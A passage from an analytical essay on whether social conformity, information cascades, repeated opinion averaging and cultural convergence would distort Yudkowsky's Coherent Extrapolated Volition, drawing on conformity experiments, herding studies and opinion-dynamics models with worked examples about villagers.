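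This reply works against mere compliance. In the earlier illustration, 60 people favoured a rule and 40 opposed it, for a score of −10. If 35 of the opponents only pretended to change sides, the AI would still count them as opponents and the score would stay the same. The objection therefore holds only if some opponents internalize the view, though not all of them have to. If 10 of the 35 sincerely changed sides, with the same strength of feeling, support would be 35 and doubled opposition 30, for a score of 5.

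Compliance can also matter indirectly. The AI can read everyone's mind, but the people it models can't read one another's unless it gives them that knowledge, so they respond to what others say. Each person who keeps quiet deprives the others of an ally, and perhaps of an argument, and people who grow up hearing the publicly stated view may come to believe it. The AI could classify every insincere statement correctly and still predict a future generation that sincerely agreed because of those statements.

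### How much private change lasts

There is evidence that social pressure changes private opinions, but less than there is for compliance. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) measured both in the same people and found that some conformity occurred only in public, while some carried over into private answers. Compliance grew with the size of the majority. Rank also seems to matter more in public. In *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* (2021), participants moved their ratings of abstract images further towards a superior's when their answers were public than when they were private.

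Studies of moral opinions have conflicting results. Keshmirian cites a 2019 study by Cornwell and colleagues in which people's private attitudes generally followed an announced majority, and a 2018 study by Rom and Conway in which people changed only their public answers to suit an observer. Moral convictions may also be harder to change than views about manners. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (2024) describes an experiment in which people conformed least when judging violations of moral norms, and more when judging violations of social norms or decency.

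Few of these studies waited long before asking again. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* (2016), 37 children rated faces again a day after seeing other children's ratings. They rated faces higher when their peers' ratings had been above their own than when their peers had agreed with them. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and lower peer ratings had no comparable effect. For adults, *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) cites a study in which changes in political attitudes persisted after people had met a unanimously opposed group.

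A lasting change may also have a good cause. Franzen and Mader report that in Mallinson and Hatemi's experiment, which had 58 participants, 38% changed their opinion on a local political issue after a group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8% after reading information that contradicted their view. The discussion might have worked through social pressure or by letting people question one another, and the comparison does not separate the two.

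*The effects of social feedback on private opinions* summarizes the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who used the word "internalization" more narrowly, for cases in which people accept a view because they find its content rewarding in itself. If sincere change usually worked this way, people would mostly internalize views that suited them, and their agreement would reveal something about their values. A defender of CEV could welcome this, but the agreement still need not come from insight, because a view can suit people for poor reasons, such as excusing what they already do.

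None of these experiments resembles the decades that an AI might extrapolate. Upbringing provides better evidence about such long periods. Asch begins *Opinions and Social Pressure* by observing that a member of a cannibal tribe accepts cannibalism as entirely proper. People raised in different societies sincerely hold incompatible moral views, and insight can't have led all of them to those views. This makes it likely that long social influence can produce sincere agreement without good reasons, but it doesn't show how often the cause is fear rather than trust or a lack of alternatives.

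### Whether knowing more would remove the fear

A defender might expect people who knew more and thought faster to stop being afraid of disagreement.

More knowledge would help where people conform because they are unsure. Deutsch and Gerard found fewer errors when the lines stayed in view than when students had to remember them. But Asch's students could see the answer, and many still gave in. Asch tried to make the majority's error so obvious that everybody would reject it, but some students still accepted it even when the lines differed by seven inches.

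Caring more about the right answer has mixed effects on conformity. Franzen and Mader describe a small study by Baron and colleagues in which a chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones. Other studies of rewards have had conflicting results. If Baron's result holds for moral questions, people might rely on others most when a question is both important and difficult, as many of the questions put to CEV would be.

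There is also little evidence that intelligence protects people from conforming. In the Bern study, students' scores on a six-puzzle intelligence test had no significant relation to conformity in the sample as a whole. Such a short test reveals little about the far more capable minds envisioned in CEV. Much faster thinkers might see through pressure that fools everyone today, but they might also be better at working out what they would lose by dissenting.

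Knowledge of what other people privately think could have a larger effect. If the extrapolated villagers learned that half their neighbours also disagreed with the mill owners, each would have allies, and in Asch's experiment a single ally reduced errors by three quarters. A consensus that rested on preference falsification might then disappear. "Knew more" could reasonably include such knowledge, though Yudkowsky does not say so.

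But some fears are justified. Learning everything about the mill owners may confirm to a villager that they would turn dissenters away. Only a change in the village, such as a second mill, would remove that danger. Such a change would also come too late for the children, who believe what they were brought up to believe and have never felt afraid. Even people with nothing to fear would have a reason to follow others, since their neighbours might know something they don't.

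## Herding when people learn from one another's choices

Villagers with no mill owners to fear can still agree for poor reasons. If they treat one another's choices as evidence, later choosers may all follow the first few and never reveal what they themselves know. Economists call this an information cascade. An AI that read the villagers' minds would find no insincerity, because each of them thinks the shared view is more likely to be right.

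### How a cascade starts

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model that year. In the standard model, people take turns choosing between two options in a fixed order, and they gain nothing by agreeing with one another. Each person has some private evidence about which option is better and sees what everyone before them chose, but not why.

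Suppose the villagers all think that a widow should keep her husband's land if she can farm it well, and they disagree only about whether widows farm well. They do, so the right answer is "keep". Each villager has known a few widows, and this experience points to the right answer two times in three. Before consulting it, each villager considers "keep" and "take" equally likely to be right.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later research, explains the model with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann chooses first and follows her own experience. Bob can tell from her choice what her experience was. If his agrees with it, he makes the same choice. If his points the other way, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Ann and Bob may therefore both choose the first option, both choose the second, or choose differently.

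- **Both say "keep".** Ann does so with probability 2/3. Bob then does so if his experience is right (2/3), or if it is wrong and the coin favours "keep" (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6), which makes 5/6 in all. The probability is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9.
- **Both say "take".** Ann does so with probability 1/3. Bob then does so if his experience is also wrong (1/3), or if it is right and the coin favours "take" (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). The probability is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.
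- **They disagree.** This has the remaining probability, 2/9.

Suppose that Ann and Bob both said "keep" but Carol's own experience favours "take". If "keep" is right, the probability that the first two chose correctly (5/9) and Carol's experience is misleading (1/3) is 5/27. If "take" is right, the probability that the first two chose wrongly (2/9) and her experience is accurate (2/3) is 4/27. The odds are 5 to 4 in favour of "keep", so it is reasonable for Carol to copy them. Ann certainly had evidence for "keep" and Bob probably did, and together their evidence outweighs hers. For the same reason, she would copy them if they had both said "take" and her own experience favoured "keep".

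Carol would now say "keep" whatever her experience had been, so her choice gives the fourth villager no new evidence. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was. If Ann and Bob disagree, their choices cancel out and Carol starts again as Ann did. Correct cascades are therefore always 5/2 times as likely as wrong ones, and the village settles on the right answer with probability 5/7 and on the wrong one with probability 2/7. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is below 0.1%, even if each person's evidence is hardly better than a guess.

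A thousand unanimous villagers would be right only 71% of the time, compared with 67% for one villager deciding alone. If three of them had voted by secret ballot, the majority would have been right 74% of the time (20/27). Together, the villagers have more than enough evidence to get the answer right, but their choices reveal almost none of it.

A slightly better-informed leader can make this worse. Suppose Ann's experience is right 70% of the time and everyone else's 67%. Bob now has no reason to toss a coin when he disagrees with her, because her evidence is better than his. He copies her, and so does everyone else. The village is then right 70% of the time, a little less often than when Ann knew no more than her neighbours, because everyone now relies on her evidence alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues think it plausible that the best-informed people often choose first, since they have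 the least to gain by waiting.

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a little more can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private experience can make people use their own judgement again, even if millions have already joined. By contrast, agreement that people enforce by punishing dissent usually gets harder to break as more people join. A cascade may have broken among 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. The share planting a new hybrid, which yielded three times as much, rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

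### Do people really herd?

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory. They randomly chose one of two urns containing different mixtures of balls. Participants took turns looking privately at a ball from the chosen urn and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money for correct guesses. When the first guesses agreed strongly enough to make copying reasonable, later participants usually copied them, including some whose own ball suggested the other urn.

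Goeree and colleagues (2007) ran a similar experiment with longer sequences of 20 or 40 people. Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed their data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. When about 90% of earlier participants had chosen the wrong urn, 77% of those who came next also chose it. When about 64% had chosen it, 57% of those who came next did too. People copied one another, but less than the theory predicts, and wrong majorities tended to shrink as the sequence went on.

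This suggests that a mistake lasts only if a majority for the worse option leads at least as large a share of the next people to choose it. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose the worse option if left alone, but 95% of the early choosers happen to pick it. If the next group goes halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. If the two groups are the same size, overall support for the worse option falls to 75%, then 45% of the following group choose it, and the better option eventually wins. Even Asch's experiments don't meet the condition, because a unanimous majority led only 37% of students to give the wrong answer.

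Most questions put to CEV would have no answer that anyone could check, unlike the contents of an urn. Musical taste is a somewhat closer comparison. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments, together known as Music Lab, in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so the researchers could watch the songs' popularity develop eight times from the same starting point.

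In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. But different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs, judged by their popularity among the independent choosers, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. The gap between popular and unpopular songs and the differences between worlds were both larger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity. Anyone who looked at a single world would have seen people agreeing more about music and might have concluded that the hits had succeeded because they were better.

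Here too van de Rijt found signs of correction. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' rankings in each half with their ranking among independent choosers. In the first experiment, the correlations rose from 0.57–0.69 in the earlier half to 0.73–0.81 in the later half. The correlation for a sample of independent choosers of the same size was 0.79, so little of the distortion remained. In the second experiment, the correlation rose in seven worlds and fell in one. In a later Music Lab study, the researchers reversed the popularity counts so that the worst songs appeared most popular. This gave the worse song a false lead in 20 pairs of songs, and the lead shrank in all 20.

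He also ran a new online experiment with seven two-option choices, ranging from wallpaper to a visual puzzle. He gave the less preferred option a false lead and continued until the results were stable. The option that people preferred when choosing alone won every time.

This is the best evidence against the objection, at least where people learn from one another without fear. If copying usually corrects itself, joint extrapolation would mostly reach the same result as individual extrapolation, and a false consensus would be temporary. But van de Rijt limits the claim to settings where nobody punishes dissenters and everyone can easily find the less popular option. In his experiments, newcomers also kept arriving with tastes they had formed elsewhere. A group that grows up together would have no such newcomers, because its later members would form their tastes among people who had already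 chosen.

### How many copiers a group can bear

Yang, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance*, calculate how much copying it takes for a group to settle on the worse of two options. Their model has individual learners, who judge the options themselves, and social learners, who respond only to how popular each option is. The "merit" of an option is the share of people who would choose it after each had fully evaluated all the information individually, including their own moral values. This is close to what individual extrapolation is meant to find, so the model can be read as an account of when joint extrapolation would produce a majority for something that most people would reject on their own.

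The answer depends on how strongly social learners respond to a majority. Suppose that the individual learners are evenly divided, and that support for one option happens to rise to 51%, one point above half. Suppose also that 52% of social learners then choose it, two points above half. If they make up 60% of the population, they add 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points to overall support. That is more than the original lead, so the lead grows. If they make up 40%, they add only 0.8 points and the lead shrinks. The threshold here is 50%. In general, for two equally good options, it is

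critical share of social learners = 1 / (slope of their response at an even split)

The slope in this example is 2, because a one-point lead attracts two extra points of support. When one option is clearly better, a group can have more social learners before it reaches the threshold. The better option wins below the threshold, but above it either option can win, depending on where opinion starts and on chance. If social learners respond to a majority only in proportion to its size, or less strongly, there is no threshold and the better option wins however many social learners there are.

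Most people sometimes copy others and sometimes judge for themselves. *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning strategies* (2023) extends the model to include such people. If copiers treat the two options symmetrically, only the average amount of individual learning affects where the group settles. For example, a group in which half the people always copy and half never do settles in the same place as one in which everybody copies half the time.

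People who copy others only to learn can still herd. In the cascade, Carol wants only the right answer, yet she follows two earlier choices every time. Her case is a counterexample to earlier work that linked responses exceeding a majority's share to the wish to fit in, and weaker responses to the wish to be right. Yang's group also treat that link as a hypothesis. The experiments that van de Rijt reviewed suggest that people usually respond too weakly for the worse option to stay ahead, but those experiments mostly involved strangers making choices of little importance.

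Copying can also help. In an extension of the model where the individual learners who favour the worse option are stubborn, that option wins if there are few social learners, but the better one has a chance if there are many. The science magazine Nautilus attributes the problem to independent thinkers who will not change their minds. An AI that removed all social influence from the extrapolation would leave such people's views as they were.

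### The reply that better-informed people would not herd

CEV depends on what people would want if they "knew more", and a defender can argue that this removes the cascade. Carol copies Ann and Bob because she cannot see their evidence. If the AI gives its model of each villager all the villagers' experiences, nobody needs to guess at anyone's reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues confirm in their review that when people can see their predecessors' evidence as well as their choices, they eventually settle on the right option.

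Even a small amount of public evidence makes a correct cascade more likely. In one calculation from the 1992 paper, each person's private evidence is right three times in four. With no public evidence, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if one piece of public evidence, as reliable as a private one, arrives on average for every thousand people, and to 98% if ten arrive.

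But what people learn, and when they learn it, also matters. Weak public evidence that arrives before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the first person's choice then reveals less about what that person knew. Learning more about other people's choices but not their reasons could strengthen a cascade. In Yang's model, when copying is strong, a majority can persist for some time after the evidence has turned against it. The "knew more" condition therefore protects well against herding only if the AI passes on the evidence itself, and it does so most reliably if people get that evidence before they start copying.

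In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same priors (their probabilities before getting any evidence) must give an event the same probability if their posteriors (their present probabilities for the event) are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The proof starts from the set of situations compatible with everything Ann and Bob commonly know. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is 70%. Then any evidence she might have within that set leads her to 70%, so the average over the whole set is 70%. The same reasoning applies to Bob's probability. Both averages cover the same situations and use the same priors, so they must be equal.

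People can get closer to common knowledge by telling each other their probabilities and revising them. Stating a probability reveals much more than making a choice does. After Ann says "keep", Bob would think she is 80% likely to be right if his experience agreed with hers, and 50% likely if it did not. Carol could tell these two cases apart from his probability, but not always from his choice.

Even ideal agreement of this kind may leave evidence unused. Suppose that Ann and Bob each toss a coin, look only at their own, and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both will say 50%, whatever they saw. They agree, and their agreement is common knowledge, but they would know the answer if they compared coins. Aumann's theorem guarantees only this agreement, so the defender still needs the AI to pool the evidence.

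The theorem also applies only to events that people can assign probabilities to, such as whether a widow's harvest will fail. Two villagers could agree about every harvest and still disagree about who should have the land, because one cares most about need and the other about keeping land in the husband's family. Neither has made a wrong prediction that evidence could correct. Someone who believes in moral facts might treat "widows should keep their land" as a claim with a probability, but the theorem would then require the two villagers to have the same priors about morality, and people from different cultures probably don't.

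There would be little reason for suspicion if the AI found that well-informed people agreed about facts, but agreement about values would need another explanation, such as goals they had shared all along, good arguments, or copying. People do copy moral judgements for respectable reasons, such as thinking a neighbour is wiser than they are. To stop such a cascade, the AI would have to share what led each person to their judgement as well as the judgement itself. It is unclear whether a moral intuition can be passed on in this way.

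### The reply that herding would show up as spread

A defender can also point out that herding is unpredictable and that CEV already has a response to unpredictability. Suppose the AI knows what every villager has experienced but cannot predict who will speak first or how the coins will fall. It finds that the village ends up at "keep" in about 71% of possible runs and at "take" in about 29%. Yudkowsky counts an outcome as spread whether it depends on true randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too hard to do, so the AI should leave the question open.

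Music Lab supports this reply. Salganik and colleagues conclude that no amount of knowledge about the songs or the participants would have removed the unpredictability, because similar groups of people given the same songs produced different hits. Even a superintelligent AI that extrapolated people who copied one another might therefore find a high spread, so the agreement within any single run would not mislead it.

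The AI can still act on some wishes when spread is high, because Yudkowsky gives uncertain prohibitions more force than uncertain requests. If the villagers came to see one of the two options as seriously wrong in 71% of possible runs, the AI might forbid it. The greater problem is that herding is often quite predictable.

The Music Lab worlds started with no downloads, but an extrapolation starts with living people, who already hold opinions. To see how much those opinions matter, suppose that 20% of the villagers judge for themselves, and 60% of these favour "keep". The other 80% copy, and an option with twice the support of the other attracts four times as many copiers. This copying rule is only an illustration, but the rest follows Yang and colleagues' equations. The village has a tipping point at just under 47% support for "keep".

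| Support for "keep" at the start | Support in the end |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14% |
| 46% | 14% |
| 47% | 91% |
| 60% | 91% |

If the AI can't tell whether support starts at 46% or 47%, it will predict two very different outcomes and should hold back. But if support starts at around 30%, it can be confident that 86% of the villagers will end up favouring "take", although 60% would favour "keep" if each judged the matter alone. Spread is low in this second case because the early majority decides the result. Spread therefore reveals herding only when opinion starts near the tipping point, and on many of the questions that matter most for moral growth, opinion would not start there. If most people now accept a practice that they would reject on reflection, as most people once accepted slavery, the early majority will favour the wrong answer.

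A prestigious group can have the same effect without a majority. If everyone knows that one family understands farming best, its members will probably speak first and the others will follow. The AI knows what the family thinks, so it can predict the village's eventual opinion almost perfectly, even when the family is wrong. It might discover the problem by rerunning the extrapolation with somebody else speaking first. But spread covers only the ways the extrapolation could actually go, and the family may speak first in nearly all of them.

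## Repeated influence and the loss of cultural differences

In a cascade, each villager chooses only once, but people who grow up together hear one another's opinions for decades and revise their own many times. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of this process. Each person's view is a number between 0 and 1, and in every round they replace it with a weighted average of the views around them, usually including their own. The weights represent how much people trust one another and stay the same from round to round.

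Golub and Jackson (2010) use this model in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* to study when a large society learns the truth. They note that the same equation could also describe people who adjust their behaviour to match their neighbours', including under social pressure. People who are learning and people who are conforming can therefore go through exactly the same sequence of views.

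### Three villages

Suppose villages A, B and C disagree about whether grown children should live with their parents. Each village's view is a number from 0 (they certainly shouldn't) to 1 (they certainly should). Everyone within a village agrees, so each village counts as one person in the model.

| | Weight on A's view | Weight on B's view | Weight on C's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
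| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If A starts at 1 and the others at 0, after one round A's view is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and each of the other two has moved to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The next table shows how the views change in this case and in another where only C starts at 1.

| Round | Only A starts at 1: A, B, C | Only C starts at 1: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 |
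| 2 | 0.72, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.69, 0.62, 0.62 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.22 |
| In the end | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 |

The villages reach complete agreement in both cases. One village in three began in favour each time, so the plain average of the starting views is 0.33. The villages end up well above that average if the supporter is A, which the others trust, and well below it if the supporter is C.

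The final figures follow from each village's share of influence, which is the weight of its starting view in the eventual agreement. A village's share is the sum of all three shares, each multiplied by the weight that its holder gives to that village. For A this means

A's share = 0.8 × A's share + 0.4 × (B's share + C's share)

The shares add up to 1, so the bracket equals 1 minus A's share, which makes A's share 2/3. B and C are in the same position, so they get 1/6 each. In the MIT lecture *The DeGroot Learning Model*, Wolitzky (2022) emphasizes that these shares do not depend on anyone's initial opinions.

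A's influence comes partly from giving little weight to the others' views. If it gave its own view a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, its share would fall from 2/3 to 0.4, even though B and C gave it the same weight as before. According to Wolitzky, everyone has equal influence only if the weights each person receives, including from themselves, add up to 1. With the original weights, A receives 1.6 and the others 0.7 each.

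Repeatedly averaging opinions always ends in agreement if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through other people, and at least one person gives some weight to their own view. Groups that ignore each other can settle on different views. If nobody gives any weight to their own view, two people might swap opinions forever.

### When averaging finds the truth

Agreement of this kind can be accurate. Golub and Jackson suppose that a question has a true answer and that each person starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of it, though the estimate may be far off. The final agreement then gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the society grows if, and only if, the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero, because otherwise that person's error still affects the agreement however large the society becomes.

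Suppose each person in a village talks to the miller and two neighbours, and everyone, including the miller, weights their contacts equally. Each person's influence is then proportional to their number of contacts. With 1,000 villagers besides the miller, the miller has 1,000 contacts and everyone else has three, which makes 4,000 in all, so the miller has a quarter of the influence. The share would still be a quarter with a million villagers, so a quarter of the miller's error would remain in the village's opinion however many people took part.

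A small group can do the same damage if everyone pays it some attention, even indirectly, and that attention doesn't shrink as the society grows. Golub and Jackson also note that how quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they are right. So an AI could not treat quick agreement as a sign that the extrapolated people had found a good answer.

The first round of averaging may be rational, since under standard statistical assumptions, weighting each estimate by its reliability makes the best use of the evidence. In later rounds, people mistakenly treat their neighbours' revised views as fresh evidence and count the same information repeatedly. A defender of CEV could reasonably expect people who thought better to notice this mistake and stop. That would help most with questions of fact, where they could trace each piece of evidence to its source.

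The requirement that errors have no common tendency is harder to meet in ethics. If nearly everyone starts with the same prejudice, averaging preserves it, no matter who has the most influence. Averaging also can't take people beyond the range of views they started with. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school among the present practices that our descendants might find horrifying. If hardly anyone now objects to sending children to school, averaging won't lead humanity to condemn it. Somebody would have to find a new reason and convince others.

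### What happens to real estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in Zurich that tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. In groups of twelve, 144 students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles, estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing about the others.

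As a group, the students were fairly accurate at first. For the murders, their typical first estimate (the geometric mean, which limits the effect of very high guesses) was 174, and the true figure was 198. When students could see others' answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's typical estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. On a scale from 0, when the true answer lay outside all twelve estimates, to 6, when it lay in the middle, groups that shared information scored about one point lower than groups that did not.

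The students also became more confident in their answers than those who had seen nothing. This may be the most troubling result for CEV, because firmer support raises coherence whatever its cause.

The individual students did gain something, however. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity in which all three quantities are averages of squared distances:

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity of the estimates

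Suppose the group's error is 4 and diversity is 9, so the average individual error is 13. If conversation reduces diversity to 3 and leaves the group's error at 4, the average individual error falls to 7. The typical member is now more accurate, but the group is not. This helps a student who wants the right answer, but an AI that had extrapolated everyone separately could average their estimates itself. It would get the same accuracy and also have a record of how much people disagreed.

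Social influence can also improve the group's estimate. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published an online experiment in which 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the number of calories in a plate of food. In some networks of 40 people everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one person was connected to everybody. Participants saw their contacts' average guess and could revise their own twice.

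Across 13 of the equal networks, the standard deviation of the guesses fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10%, and the error of its median by 12%. The group's mean and median improved because people whose first guesses were far from the truth revised them more, which gave the more accurate people more influence on the result.

In the networks with one central person, the outcome depended on whether that person's first guess pulled the others towards the truth or away from it. *Penn Study* (Lerner, 2017), a university news article, reports Centola's finding that these central people misled their groups more often than they helped them. They were also just as influential on subjects they knew little about.

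These results give defenders of CEV some reason for optimism about joint extrapolation if the people who are hardest to persuade tend to be right. That seems plausible for calorie estimates. But in ethics, these people include fanatics as well as those who have thought most carefully, and averaging would give both groups extra influence.

The AI could not guarantee a good result by giving everyone equal influence, either. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence tended to help when the first estimates included some wildly high guesses, because those guesses distort a plain average and the influential person is unlikely to have made one of them. Equal influence did better when extreme guesses were rarer. The experiments covered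 only numerical questions with a true answer, so it is unclear which arrangement would suit a moral disagreement, or how anyone could check.

### How disagreement survives

Real communities don't usually reach complete agreement, however long they talk. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed DeGroot's model so that people never entirely let go of their starting views. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the rule, in which θ (theta) is a person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1:

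new view = (1 − θ) × weighted average of current views + θ × starting view

If all three villages have a θ of 0.5 and only A starts at 1, A ends at 0.875 and the others at 0.25. Even with a θ of 0.1, a difference remains, with A ending at about 0.72 and the others at about 0.56.

The implications for CEV depend on how one interprets the starting view. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, treats it as a private opinion that never changes, and the other view as the one a person expresses. Under that interpretation, an AI that read minds could recover the original 1, 0 and 0 and ignore everything the villagers had said since.

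But people's private opinions may also change over a lifetime. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version in which people have a series of discussions, starting each one with the views they held at the end of the last. With θ at 0.5, A is at 0.875 and the others are at 0.25 after the first discussion. After the second they are at 0.80 and 0.41, and after the third at 0.75 and 0.50. Eventually they all reach 0.67, the same value they would have reached with no stubbornness. The same could happen across generations, if people come to believe the views they express and their children start with those views.

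Clearer communication might speed up the loss of cultural differences. In Banerjee and Compte's model (*Consensus and Disagreement*, 2022), people choose how much weight to keep giving their own first opinion. When messages get garbled, they do best to keep that weight substantial, and some disagreement remains. They choose DeGroot's pure averaging, and reach consensus, only if they understand one another perfectly. Better-informed and more intelligent people would presumably misunderstand one another less often, so they might have less reason to hold on to their differences.

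Disagreement can also survive when people stop listening to those whose views differ too much from their own. Suppose six people hold views of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and each averages only the views within 0.3 of their own. After one round, three of them are at 0.1 and three at 0.9. Each group is now unanimous, and the two groups are too far apart to influence each other. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* treats people's choice of whom to listen to as something that can keep opinion diverse across a population despite social influence.

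### Customs that can't be averaged

Many cultural differences are between practices with no middle ground, such as burying the dead and cremating them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, described in 1985 how such customs spread through conformist transmission, in which people are disproportionately likely to adopt the most common custom. If 60% of adults bury their dead, a child who copies one adult at random has a 60% chance of learning to do so, while a conformist child has a higher chance.

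For example, suppose 60% of the adults in a village practise burial, and each child looks at three randomly chosen adults and does what most of them do. The chance that at least two of the three practise burial is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, so about 65% of the next generation will practise it. The share rises to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over the following four generations, and passes 99% in the sixth. In another village, where 40% practise burial at first, fewer than 1% do by the sixth generation. Copying the majority can be a sensible way to learn, because a common custom has often served people well, but it would also spread a common custom that hadn't.

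Conformist transmission removes differences within each village and increases the difference between them, but only while the villages stay apart. If the village that favours burial is twice as large as the other and all the children learn from a single mixed population, burial starts at about 53%. Because it is the more common custom, it eventually replaces the smaller village's custom everywhere.

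In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a model that also explains why differences might last among people in contact. It has a hundred villages on a ten-by-ten grid. Each village's culture consists of five features, such as language and style of dress, and each feature can take any of ten forms. At every step the computer picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. The chance that they interact equals the proportion of features they have in common. If they interact, the first village adopts its neighbour's form of one feature on which they differ.

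Villages that share two features out of five therefore have a 40% chance of interacting when the computer picks them. If they interact, they then share three features, and their chance rises to 60%. Neighbours that are somewhat alike tend to become identical, while neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. The process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. By then there are usually a few large regions, each with a uniform culture that has nothing in common with the culture of the region next to it.

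In Axelrod's simulations, about three regions survived on average. With fifteen possible forms for each feature, about twenty survived, and with five forms, usually just one did. Fewer regions also survived when villages could interact over longer distances, and when cultures had more features, because neighbours were then more likely to share at least one. In 2003, Konstantin Klemm and colleagues showed that rare random changes could remove the remaining boundaries too, by giving neighbouring cultures something in common again.

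In Axelrod's model, no form of any feature is better than another, so none of the convergence comes from insight. The model also suggests that "had grown up farther together" describes the conditions in which cultural differences are least likely to last. People who know more have more in common, and people who grow up together for longer have more contact and more time to influence each other. A superintelligent AI that modelled all of humanity in this way might predict a single culture where a more realistic forecast would include several.

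### What the AI would see

The AI might not be able to tell from spread that any of this had happened. Chance determines which cultures survive in Axelrod's model and how some herds form, and the AI could respond to that uncertainty by holding back. But in DeGroot's averaging, the weights and starting views fully determine the outcome. Even if the AI knew only that A gives its own view a weight between 0.75 and 0.85, it could predict that the villages would agree somewhere between 0.62 and 0.73. Conformist transmission in a large population is also predictable unless the two customs start out almost equally common.

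Reading people's private volitions would not help either. By the end, the people of B and C sincerely think that grown children should probably live with their parents, and no one could tell from that view that two thirds of it came from A.

A defender could object that real people don't average opinions mechanically. They may trust A because it has usually been right, which would make A's influence good. That is sometimes true, but people also trust others for being rich, familiar or numerous.

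### Whether people need to agree in the end

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, rejects the idea that people need a common endpoint. It cites Yudkowsky's proposal as an example of the view that a society has some deep objective that everyone's better self would endorse, so disagreements ultimately come from misunderstanding. Leibo and his colleagues think that argument can't settle much of the disagreement in societies. They think people can live together because they have ways of preventing and resolving conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate in each situation.

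That sense of what is appropriate varies between communities and is often arbitrary. People follow many conventions because of precedent, so two communities may have different conventions without either having overlooked a fact. On this view, if the AI found that everyone would eventually follow A's convention, the finding would be evidence of A's influence but not of how people should live. Leibo and his colleagues also suspect that efforts to align people's values may end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

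The opposing view is that some differences deserve to disappear. Yudkowsky believes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and points out how recently black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus. The end of segregation removed some variety from the world, but we shouldn't regret that loss. A pluralist can accept this. Leibo and his colleagues themselves acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can sustain bad behaviour as well as good.

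The models work the same way for both kinds of difference. If A's starting view is a prejudice, averaging spreads it to B and C just as effectively as it would spread a discovery. If only C objects to slavery at first, its objection fades from 1 to 0.17. Historically, opposition to slavery grew from a minority view into an almost universal one. Averaging could have produced that change only if the early opponents had influence far out of proportion to their numbers. Arguments, testimony and political struggle are a more natural explanation, although conformity may account for many of the last people to change their minds.

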